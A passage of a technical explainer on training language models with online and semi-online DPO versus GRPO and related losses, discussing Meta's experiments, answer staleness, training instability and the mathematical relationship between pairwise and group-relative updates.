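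The Meta researchers ran GRPO only with $s = 1$ and left semi-online GRPO to future work. The proof behind PPO's correction for old answers assumes a separate advantage for each token, but GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage, and *DeepSeekMath* offers no proof of its own. With fully fresh answers, clipping had no effect. The researchers' formula also omits GRPO's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation, which makes it close to Dr. GRPO. They used eight answers per prompt, which scored 58.1% on Math500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 55.7% for four answers and 57.6% for twelve.

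### The results

The chat scores in the table are those given by GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
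| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The headings of the paper's own chat table appear to have two columns in the wrong order. The scores here follow a later table in the paper that repeats some of them.)

Whether the answers were refreshed mattered far more than how often. On Math500, the semi-online and online results all lie between 57.2% and 58.9%, with standard errors of just over one point, so their order means little. DPO learned as well from answers generated by a copy of the policy up to 99 updates old as from those generated by the current policy. On the NuminaMath test problems, offline DPO scored 36.4%, and the other four methods scored between 38.8% and 39.6%.

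In chat, offline DPO achieved only about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and just under half on Arena-Hard. The comparison between semi-online and online training is less clear than in mathematics. With GPT-4o as the judge on Arena-Hard, semi-online DPO with $s = 10$ scored more than seven points below online DPO, but with an older GPT-4 judge the two were almost level, at 59.4 and 60.1. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on the same benchmark under GPT-4o but lower under the older judge, 55.0 to 60.1, so these results don't establish which of the two losses is better for chat.

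Training on one task did not carry over well to the other. Online DPO on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score only from 32.0 to 36.2, and online DPO on chat lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A run on both tasks reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Its chat score was higher than the chat-only run's, possibly because it used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000. The run also shows that one pairwise loss can handle both kinds of reward in the same batch. DPO depends only on which answer is better, so a correctness check and a reward model don't need a common scale.

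### Why DPO and GRPO scored alike

*Ultra-DPO* gives a theoretical reason. If the fresh pairs cover all the answers the policy can give, online DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning with a reward model, and it also inherits the reward model's errors.

The settings of the Meta experiment suggest a more direct reason. In the semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics, the researchers refreshed the reference model together with the model that generates the answers. With $s = 1$, the policy and the reference model are therefore identical at the start of every update, so every pair has a weight of one half, as at the start of ordinary DPO training. The update always pushes the correct answer up and the wrong answer down with the same strength, because no margin builds up to weaken it. A group-relative update on one correct and one wrong answer points in the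 same direction. The fully online mathematics runs therefore lacked the margin-dependent weight that most distinguishes DPO from GRPO.

In the chat experiment the reference model stayed fixed, so margins could grow, but $\beta$ was only 0.01. If the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 10, the margin is 0.1 and DPO's weight is 0.475. A difference of 50 lowers the weight to 0.378. DPO's weight was therefore nearly constant here too, unless the policy moved very far from the reference model. The similar scores are good evidence that a pairwise loss works on fresh answers, but weaker evidence about a loss whose updates depend strongly on the margin, such as SLIME.

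### How training became unstable

DPO training often diverged suddenly. The remedy was a setting in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, which is unrelated to the clipping limit. For a steady gradient $g$, the step is proportional to

$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

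| Gradient | Step with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Step with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the smaller $\epsilon$, Adam takes almost as large a step for a tiny gradient as for one a thousand times bigger. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this makes updates noisy where the loss is nearly flat. This would be a particular problem for DPO with a fixed reference model, because its gradient is supposed to shrink as pairs become well separated, but Adam scales it back up. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ made the mathematics runs more stable. It also slows learning, though a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can compensate.

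Answer length was a problem in both tasks, in opposite directions. In mathematics, the starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the pairs initially favoured short answers. If the reference model was never refreshed, online DPO could exaggerate this preference until the answers became too short to be useful and the validation reward fell. With refreshes, answers slowly grew longer.

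In chat, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The researchers left the reward unchanged but chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on separate prompts. AlpacaEval also adjusts for length. These adjustments may not remove every effect of the reward model's bias. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) showed in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* how quickly online training exploits a faulty reward. They added a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 100 steps, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 3% to 95% in a model that answered directly, and from 1% to 96% in one that wrote out its reasoning first.

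Entropy also fell during the mathematics runs with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, so neither loss avoided the fall. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of one half, but only 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Low entropy makes a policy's answers more alike, which is a problem for any method that needs both right and wrong answers to the same prompt. The offline run showed no fall, but there the researchers measured entropy on the starting model's answers, which couldn't reveal a change in the policy. An entropy bonus did not reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because the rewards are graded and improvement is more gradual.

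The longest refresh interval, $s = 100$, worked in mathematics but was too unstable in chat. One pass over the 1,000 chat prompts took only about 32 steps, so the policy would have trained on the same prompts about three times between refreshes. The chat runs also used the smaller Adam constant and a fixed reference model, both of which had caused problems in mathematics. The instability may therefore be due more to these settings than to chat as a task.

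### The anchor online

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning term like SLIME's anchor, which had helped on fixed pairs. They added it to online and semi-online DPO in mathematics, at ten times SLIME's weight. It improved neither the validation reward nor the entropy. They explain that the chosen answers' log-probabilities did not fall much without the term, so it had little to correct. Dividing the term by answer length made the results worse by favouring short answers.

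That explanation needs some care, because the measurement means something different online. Offline training follows the same stored answers throughout, so a fall in their probability is easy to see. Online training measures new answers each time, and the policy tends to generate answers to which it assigns high probability. If an earlier correct answer became very unlikely, it would stop appearing in the data, and its decline would not be measured. Fresh sampling still offers some protection against the harm, because if probability moves to a bad answer, the policy starts to generate that answer and the correctness check can mark it as wrong.

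The result suggests that a margin loss on fresh answers may not need SLIME's anchor. The evidence is weaker for chat, where no answer is known to be correct and the researchers did not test the term.

### GRPO on older answers

A longer refresh interval saves time because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) adopted semi-online DPO for this reason, citing the Meta result. Its model proposes protein sequences, several predictors score them, and training continues for several steps before the next round.

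Later studies tested GRPO on older answers, a case the Meta researchers left open. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained five models for 4,096 updates each. They compared standard GRPO, which refreshed its answers every 4 updates, with GRPO and a modified version, μ-GRPO, both refreshed every 1,024 updates. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

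| Model | GRPO, $s = 4$ | GRPO, $s = 1{,}024$ | μ-GRPO, $s = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

Plain GRPO lost 4 to 9 points with the longer interval, partly because the usual clipping limits removed more tokens as the answers aged. With much wider limits, GRPO learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

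Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to bad answers that training had already made very unlikely. Suppose one token in such an answer has an importance ratio of 0.0001 and the next has a ratio of 0.9. GRPO still gives the second token a weight of 0.9, although the policy now reaches that point about 10,000 times less often than before. Removing only the very unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. By default, μ-GRPO discards an entire bad answer if any of its token ratios falls below a very small limit. Wang and colleagues stabilised CISPO and SAPO with a similar rule.

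Even with this change, some refreshing helped. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO averaged 45.7% when the starting model wrote all the answers, 46.1% with two rounds of answers, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight, so refreshing more often did not always help. Across the five models, μ-GRPO cut training time by a factor of about 1.5 compared with standard GRPO. The study reports each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks themselves, which can hide a later decline.

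Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, also found that stale data hurts plain GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and rewards were significantly lower when they refreshed the answers every 64 steps instead of every step, with the total amount of data kept the same. The gap closed when they limited every token's probability ratio before computing the loss and refreshed the reference model every 12 to 24 steps. Refreshing the reference model at every step made the reward collapse, so its refresh interval needs to be tuned separately from that of the answers.

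*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem in terms of effective sample size. Old answers can have extreme importance weights, so a few of them dominate an update. For weights $w_i$, the effective sample size is usually calculated as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Eight answers with equal weights count as eight, but if one has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, they count as about 1.8. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when this number falls, and training stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old.

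DPO has no importance weights that can become extreme and no clipping that removes the signal from old answers. This may be why it tolerated $s = 100$ in mathematics without a modified loss. μ-GRPO and the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) match or exceed GRPO with older answers, so the reason can't be that group methods inherently need the latest ones. The 2026 paper reports equal or better results on competition mathematics and programming with fewer samples.

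### A study that appears to disagree

Bhaskar and colleagues found that GRPO scored about five points higher than DPO on average, which seems to contradict the Meta result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models on about 7,500 WildChat prompts and tested them on chat, creative writing, instruction following and general knowledge. In the eight comparisons where training began with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO led by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

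Bhaskar and colleagues call their method "on-policy DPO", but the model wrote the answers once, before DPO training began. In the Meta experiment's terms this is offline DPO, so their study compares offline DPO with online GRPO. The two studies agree reasonably well where they overlap. Both used GPT-4o as judge. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without written-out reasoning, Bhaskar and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores of 37.2 for DPO and 45.6 for GRPO. The Meta researchers found 39.4 for offline DPO and 59.1 for GRPO, with a different reward model and more training.

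GRPO's lead grew to between 12 and 24 points when training began from base models, which had only learned to predict text. Poor starting answers probably limit what DPO can learn from pairs generated once, while GRPO can learn from better answers as the model produces them. Sampling during training did not guarantee a better score, though, since PPO also does it and scored more than 10 points below DPO on the Qwen base model.

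### Other models and sizes

The Meta experiment shows that online DPO can match GRPO on one 8-billion-parameter model, even when the answers aren't completely fresh. It doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, because the standard errors for mathematics come only from sampling 50 solutions to each test problem. The starting model had also been trained extensively already, so the results may not carry over to base models.

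*Humanline* adds some support. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of their offline versions. The offline answers came from other models, so this comparison was less favourable to offline training than Meta's. With the modified loss and a regularly refreshed reference model, training on suitable offline data did as well as online training. Liu and colleagues report that the improvement over ordinary offline training persists at 27 billion parameters, which is evidence that the method scales, but they didn't repeat Meta's comparison of refresh intervals at that size.

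Rankings of methods can change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics with the same code. At 0.5 billion parameters, offline DPO scored 34.0% on GSM8K and a version of online GRPO scored 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods tested scored within about half a point of one another.

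Among the offline methods, SimPO went from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Part of this reversal came from the larger SimPO model following the required answer format especially well. Li ran no online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether GRPO kept its lead at those sizes.

The evidence on how staleness affects larger models is mixed. In the DeepMind experiment, shuffling the order of saved pairs hurt larger policies less on two of three tasks, which suggests that larger models might tolerate longer refresh intervals. But in the study by Tian and colleagues, plain GRPO lost the most on the largest model, which was also the only one where μ-GRPO failed to recover the full score.

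## One group of eight answers under both kinds of loss

Online DPO and GRPO gave similar results on mathematics in the Meta experiment, although their formulas look very different. Working through one group of answers shows that their first updates can be almost the same, and why later updates differ. Suppose the policy has just generated eight answers to a mathematics problem, and an automatic check gives two of them a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the pass rate $p$ is 0.25.

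### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

With rewards of 0 and 1, the group's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, here 0.433. A right answer's advantage is therefore $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and a wrong answer's is $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. In general,

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

GRPO multiplies each advantage by a score, the answer's clipped importance ratio averaged over its tokens, and then averages the products over the group. Right answers make up a share $p$ of the group, so their combined weight is $pA^+ = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Wrong answers make up the remaining $1-p$, and their combined weight is the same number with a minus sign. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximises

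$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\text{mean score of right answers} - \text{mean score of wrong answers}\big)$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives this form and notes that the difference between the two means equals the average difference over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the example, GRPO therefore contrasts all 12 such pairs with equal weight. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already described GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards as preference optimisation over groups.

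*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) extends the result to graded rewards. The contrast is then between answers above the group's mean reward and answers below it, with each answer weighted in proportion to the size of its advantage. In the earlier group with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the best answer gets 57% of the weight on the above-mean side and the second-best gets 43%.

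### The first update

At the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, GRPO's gradient is a sum of the answers' log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. Ignoring the division by length for now, the coefficient is the answer's advantage divided by the group size of eight.

To compare this with DPO, take all 12 pairs and average their losses. Lanchantin and colleagues call this GroupDPO:

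$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} = \frac{1}{N^+N^-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\;\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_i - \beta h_j\big)$$

Here $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $h$ is the log-ratio to the reference model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy, the sampling policy and the reference model are identical. Every margin is then zero, so DPO's gradient gives each pair a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each answer's coefficient is the number of pairs it appears in times 0.05, divided by 12, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong.

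| Answer | Pairs containing it | GRPO coefficient | GroupDPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | 6 | 0.217 | 0.025 |
| Each wrong answer | 2 | −0.072 | −0.0083 |

In both columns, a right answer counts three times as much as a wrong one. The two updates point in the same direction, but GRPO's is 8.7 times as long. Adam rescales each step, which largely removes a constant factor like this.

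The same agreement holds for any group with both right and wrong answers, but the factor between the two updates depends on the pass rate $p$. GroupDPO gives every such group the same total strength, while GRPO's strength is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's update is 6.6 times as long as GroupDPO's when one answer in eight is right, and 10 times as long when four in eight are. Over a batch of different prompts, the two methods' updates therefore point in slightly different directions even at the start.

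Answer length can cause a larger difference. If the right answers have 200 tokens and the wrong ones 600, GRPO's division by length changes the ratio between their coefficients from 3:1 to 9:1, while DPO's stays at 3:1. The two losses agree again if GRPO drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or if DPO averages its log-ratios over tokens.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. Without clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are both sums of the same pairwise terms with positive weights. The paper calls the methods equivalent up to those weights, but different weights can produce quite different updates. In the example, the weights match only because every margin is zero.

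### Weights that shrink as the margin grows

Suppose the reference model stays fixed and, after some training, one right answer has an implicit reward 2 higher than the other seven, which are all equal. The weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ on each of its pairs falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so its GroupDPO coefficient falls from 0.025 to 0.006. The other right answer's coefficient stays at 0.025, and each wrong answer's shrinks from −0.0083 to −0.0052. GRPO's advantages stay at 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones.

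The two losses can still be combined despite this difference. DPO's weight is always positive, so GroupDPO always pushes right answers up and wrong answers down, as GRPO does. Adding the losses changes how much each answer counts, but with right-or-wrong rewards they never push an answer in opposite directions. IPO is harder to combine with GRPO because it can pull a pair of answers back together while GRPO keeps pushing them apart.

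A weight that depends on the margin might even improve GRPO. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* treats the lack of one as a flaw, because GRPO gives every right answer the same coefficient, whether it is barely or far ahead of the wrong ones. GRPO also gives every wrong answer the same coefficient, even if the policy still assigns it a high probability.

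With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20. For two answers of 1,000 tokens, GSPO's clipping removes the gradient once the difference has grown by about 0.7 in one batch. If the reference model is refreshed every batch, as in Meta's mathematics runs, the margin reaches only 0.07, which gives a weight of 0.48.

### Two starting points for measuring change

DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while the importance ratios in GRPO and GSPO measure how far it has moved from the sampling policy. With a fixed reference, the DPO margin can therefore reflect thousands of updates, while the importance ratio reflects only the few since the last round of sampling.

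Adding the two losses also means that clipping no longer limits the whole update, because the DPO term can keep raising the probability of an answer that GSPO has already clipped.

Using the sampling policy as the reference removes this mismatch. DPO's log-ratio $h_i$ is then the logarithm of the answer's full importance ratio, and dividing it by length gives the logarithm of GSPO's ratio:

$$\frac{h_i}{|y_i|} = \log s_i$$

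Both losses now depend on the same quantity, and the training code could drop a pair from the DPO term whenever GSPO clips either answer in it. With only one update per round of sampling, GSPO never clips, so the code doesn't need to drop any pairs.

The drawback is that DPO's reference no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. A separate KL penalty against an older model would have to do that, and GRPO's original formula already includes one. Refreshing the reference at every step can also be risky. Training collapsed when the *Humanline* experiments did this, although Meta's mathematics runs did it without trouble.

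### Rewards with more than two values

With graded rewards, the two losses can conflict from the first update. A pairwise loss uses only the order of the rewards. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026), which applies language models to combinatorial optimisation, criticises DPO for counting a pair the same whether its two answers are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 1.00, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00, and an averaged DPO loss covers all six pairs. The second answer wins two of its three comparisons, so DPO raises its probability. But its reward is far below the group's mean of 0.26, so GRPO lowers its probability.

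| Reward | Comparisons won minus lost | DPO coefficient | GRPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +3 | 0.025 | 0.433 |
| 0.02 | +1 | 0.0083 | −0.138 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.0083 | −0.144 |
| 0.00 | −3 | −0.025 | −0.150 |

Weighting each pair by its difference in reward solves this. At the first update, the gradient of the weighted DPO loss points in the same direction as GRPO's, for the same reason as with the squared-error loss of Yao and colleagues. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* describes a loss of this type, BOPO, which weights each pair by its quality gap divided by the average gap. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a DPO-style loss to GRPO and uses a simpler filter, leaving out pairs whose rewards are too close.

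Discarding the size of reward differences can also help when a reward model is unreliable. GRPO already discards part of this information when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, it discards all of it, because only the order of the two rewards affects the result (*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, 2025). Right-or-wrong rewards can differ by only one amount, so there is no size information to lose.

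### Groups with different numbers of pairs

Eight answers form 7 pairs of one right and one wrong answer if one is right, 12 if two are right, and 16 if four are. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they form no such pairs, but GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group either.

For the other groups, the changing number of pairs raises the question of how much each prompt should count, and group methods face the same question. At the first update, there are three simple ways to treat the sum of a group's pair losses:

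| Treatment of the sum | Strength of a group's update | Equivalent group method |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | Proportional to $p(1-p)$ | Dr. GRPO |
| Divide by the square root of the number of pairs | Proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | GRPO |
| Divide by the number of pairs | The same for every mixed group | None of those above |

GroupDPO uses the last of these. To make a pairwise loss weight prompts the way GRPO does, a developer only needs to change the divisor.

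The number of pairs also affects how much compute and memory training needs. A group of 16 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers has 64 pairs. Processing them one at a time means running the model on the same answers repeatedly, while processing the whole group together can exhaust the memory. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It first runs the model on each answer without storing what it would need for a gradient, and uses the resulting log-probabilities to calculate a coefficient for each answer. It then trains on each answer separately, multiplying the answer's log-probability by that fixed coefficient. This gives the same gradient as the full pairwise loss but requires one extra pass through the model. A pairwise loss can then run in the same kind of training code as GRPO, with the coefficient in place of the advantage.

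With right-or-wrong rewards, the eight rewards determine all 12 comparisons, and GroupDPO's gradient also reduces to eight coefficients. Those coefficients add only a dependence on the current margins. The calculation therefore doesn't support Yari and Koto's argument that GRPO wastes information by reducing many comparisons to one advantage per answer. Yari and Koto also expect pairs to strengthen the penalty on wrong answers when few answers are right, because each wrong answer then appears in several comparisons. But with averaged pairs and zero margins, wrong answers receive the same share of the update as under GRPO.

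### Fixed margins and fresh answers

In offline training, a stored pair can reach a fixed margin and stay there. In online training, the policy writes new answers each time, so what it learned about the old ones has to carry over to the new ones. This difference matters for SLIME, which uses a hard margin of 1.5. Afanasyev and Iov define the gap in two ways, and the per-token average is easier to compare with GSPO, whose ratio is also an average.

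Within GSPO's clipping limits, widening the gap by 1.5 would take more than 2,000 rounds on the same two answers, while reaching SimPO's target would take about 700. The effect on new answers depends on whether the loss uses a reference model.

SLIME itself uses none, so its margin depends only on the current policy's probabilities. If a right answer averages −0.5 per token, the wrong one must average −2.0 to meet the margin, a typical token probability of 0.14. A policy whose answers usually average around −0.5 would rarely produce such an answer. As wrong answers become less likely, they are sampled less often, and the ones still sampled are those that remain fairly likely. The hard margin would therefore seldom be met, and SLIME's distance loss would keep pushing the two answers apart when it would have stopped on stored pairs.

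A margin measured against a refreshed reference model would never be met. The gap starts at zero with each new batch and stays far below 1.5, so the push from SLIME's distance loss would remain at its starting value of about 1.19. In effect, the margin loss would become a contrast with constant weights, as GRPO already is. With a fixed reference model, the gap can build up over many batches, but only if what the policy learns from earlier answers carries over to later ones. Part of the change also cancels out, because the policy's own answers, right or wrong, have on average become more likely than under the reference model.

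SLIME's main text instead defines the gap as a difference between total log-probabilities. With that definition, two or three rounds of GSPO could add 1.5 to the gap for answers of 1,000 tokens, but the gap would mostly reflect differences in length.

A fixed margin of 1.5 is a poor fit for fresh answers, but a smaller one might work. Developers could match the margin to the change that clipping allows, or start it at zero and raise it during training, as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* proposes. They could also omit the margin and rely on clipping to stop the updates. There is some evidence that separation carries over to new problems. On one mathematics benchmark, Yari and Koto measured how much higher a Gemma model's average log-probability was for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 2.7 times as large after training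 with their pairwise term as after GRPO alone.

### What happened when researchers combined the losses

Lanchantin and colleagues tested both GroupDPO and a direct sum of the two losses on mathematics:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}$$

GroupDPO did about as well as DPO with one randomly chosen pair per prompt. Adding GRPO did not substantially change the reward or the entropy.

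The calculation explains much of this. If a developer picks one right and one wrong answer at random, each of the two right answers has a one-in-two chance of being picked, and each of the six wrong answers has a one-in-six chance. Averaged over many draws, the coefficients are 0.05/2 = 0.025 and −0.05/6 = −0.0083, the same as GroupDPO's, so using all the pairs only makes the update less noisy.

The sum was also a weak test of whether the losses conflict. The Meta researchers tried $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. Because their version of GRPO omits the usual divisions, its coefficients for the example are 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces these to 0.0075 and −0.0025, which makes the GroupDPO update 30% longer without changing its direction. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the update is only 3% longer. Adam rescales the step, so even the larger increase would have little effect.

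This explanation assumes that the combined runs refreshed the reference model at every step, as the main online runs on mathematics did. The researchers did not report how closely the two gradients agreed during training, so the claim that they match after the first update is an inference. The result also does not show what would happen with graded rewards, a fixed reference model, a margin loss or a much larger share of GRPO.

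Leng and colleagues did find a benefit from using all pairs. They trained the base Qwen3-4B model online on mathematics and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. Some runs included a fine-tuning term on the correct answers, similar to SLIME's anchor.

| Online training | Without fine-tuning term | With fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |

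Leng and colleagues prove that averaging over all pairs gives the same expected gradient as random-pair DPO with equal or lower variance, which may explain the gain. Three other group losses gave similar scores, from 44.1 to 46.6 without the fine-tuning term and from 47.3 to 47.6 with it. The term also prevented some runs from collapsing, whereas the Meta researchers had found no benefit from it. Meta started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and a base model may need the extra stability more. Leng and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its performance on mathematics tasks, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence.

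The offline results suggest that the choice of pair matters as well. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 48.5 over all benchmarks with random pairs and 52.0 with all pairs. Using only the best and worst answers achieved more than half of that improvement, with an average of 50.5. On a smaller Gemma model, random pairs did slightly better than all pairs (32.8 against 31.8).

Yari and Koto's experiment is a better test of a combined loss, because the pairwise term had more influence. They adjusted its weight during training to keep its share of the total loss within a set range. They also used graded rewards, which combined correctness with scores for format and for how well the model judged its own confidence. The pairwise term therefore ranked the answers in a group even when all of them were right or all were wrong, and it could differ from GRPO at the first update. The table shows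 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's single-attempt accuracy after training on GSM8K with groups of eight answers.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with pairs | GSPO | GSPO with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.4 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| AMC23 | 45.0 | 47.8 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| MinervaMath | 35.2 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| AQUA-RAT | 59.0 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 27.4 | 30.2 | 29.1 | 33.2 |

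The pairwise term helped on every benchmark except GSM8K, where the scores hardly changed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern with GRPO. The gains are small, though, and are reported without error ranges. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems with eight attempts each, the improvement over GRPO is about four more correct answers out of 240. The gain also depended on $\beta$, whose best value varied between models and benchmarks.

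These results show that a DPO-style term can run alongside both GRPO and GSPO without destabilising them, at least on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The results also fit the calculation, which predicts little change when the two updates are parallel and more change when graded rewards or a larger weight make the pairwise term matter. But Yari and Koto's setup differed from Meta's in the model, the rewards, the weighting and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the different results.

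## GRPO with two answers per prompt

DPO learns from a single pair of answers at a time, while GRPO normally contrasts all the right and wrong answers in a larger group. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) argues that GRPO "is secretly DPO" and that one pair should be enough for it too. The paper's method, 2-GRPO, is GRPO with groups of two. Developers often use 16 answers per prompt because they think a small group gives unreliable estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Generating answers can take up to 70% of training time, so smaller groups could save a lot of computation.

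If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, a pair with one of each has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. If both answers are right or both are wrong, their advantages are zero.

### The average advantage

These three values look too crude to reflect how hard a prompt is, but their averages do reflect it. At a pass rate of 0.1, a right answer has a 90% chance of being paired with a wrong one, so its advantage averages 0.9. A wrong answer has only a 10% chance of being paired with a right one, so its advantage averages −0.1. In general, the average advantage is the reward minus the pass rate:

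$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid r] = r - p$$

In a very large group, the advantage would be $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which here gives 3 and −0.33. In 2-GRPO, every mixed pair has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales the advantages of all mixed pairs by the same factor.

Wu and colleagues say that the average updates of 2-GRPO and large-group GRPO differ only by a scaling factor, but this factor depends on the pass rate, so it changes how much each prompt counts. Apart from length normalization, the average 2-GRPO update is the gradient of the pass rate itself, which Dr. GRPO also follows. By Bay and Yearick's rule, a group needs about 10 answers at a pass rate of 0.5, and 28 at 0.1, for its average update to come within 5% of a very large group's. With two answers, the average update has 50% of the large-group strength at a pass rate of 0.5 and 30% at 0.1.

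### Does subtracting the wrong answer reduce noise?

Wu and colleagues also argue that the contrast makes the gradient less noisy. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients from a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. Subtracting $c$ times the second from the first gives a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(g^+ - c\,g^-) = \mathrm{Var}(g^+) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g^-) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^+, g^-)$$

If the two gradients tend to vary together, the last term is large and subtraction cancels some of the noise. Statisticians call this a control variate. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance. In 2-GRPO, $c$ is always 1, so if the two variances are equal, subtraction reduces noise only when the correlation is above 0.5.

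The algebra is correct, but such a high correlation is doubtful. For each prompt, the policy draws the two answers independently, so their gradients are uncorrelated even if the answers share a lot of text. Only differences between prompts could make the gradients vary together. Those differences are unlikely to produce much positive correlation, because log-probability gradients average to zero over all the policy's possible answers. For each prompt, the average gradient of the right answers therefore points opposite to that of the wrong ones. GRPO's division by length makes this less exact, but isn't an obvious source of strong positive correlation.

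A more convincing explanation is that the other answers in a group provide a baseline, since their rewards give an estimate of the pass rate. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse GRPO in this way, without the division by the standard deviation. They show that its gradient is the average, over all pairs in the group, of

$$\tfrac12\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

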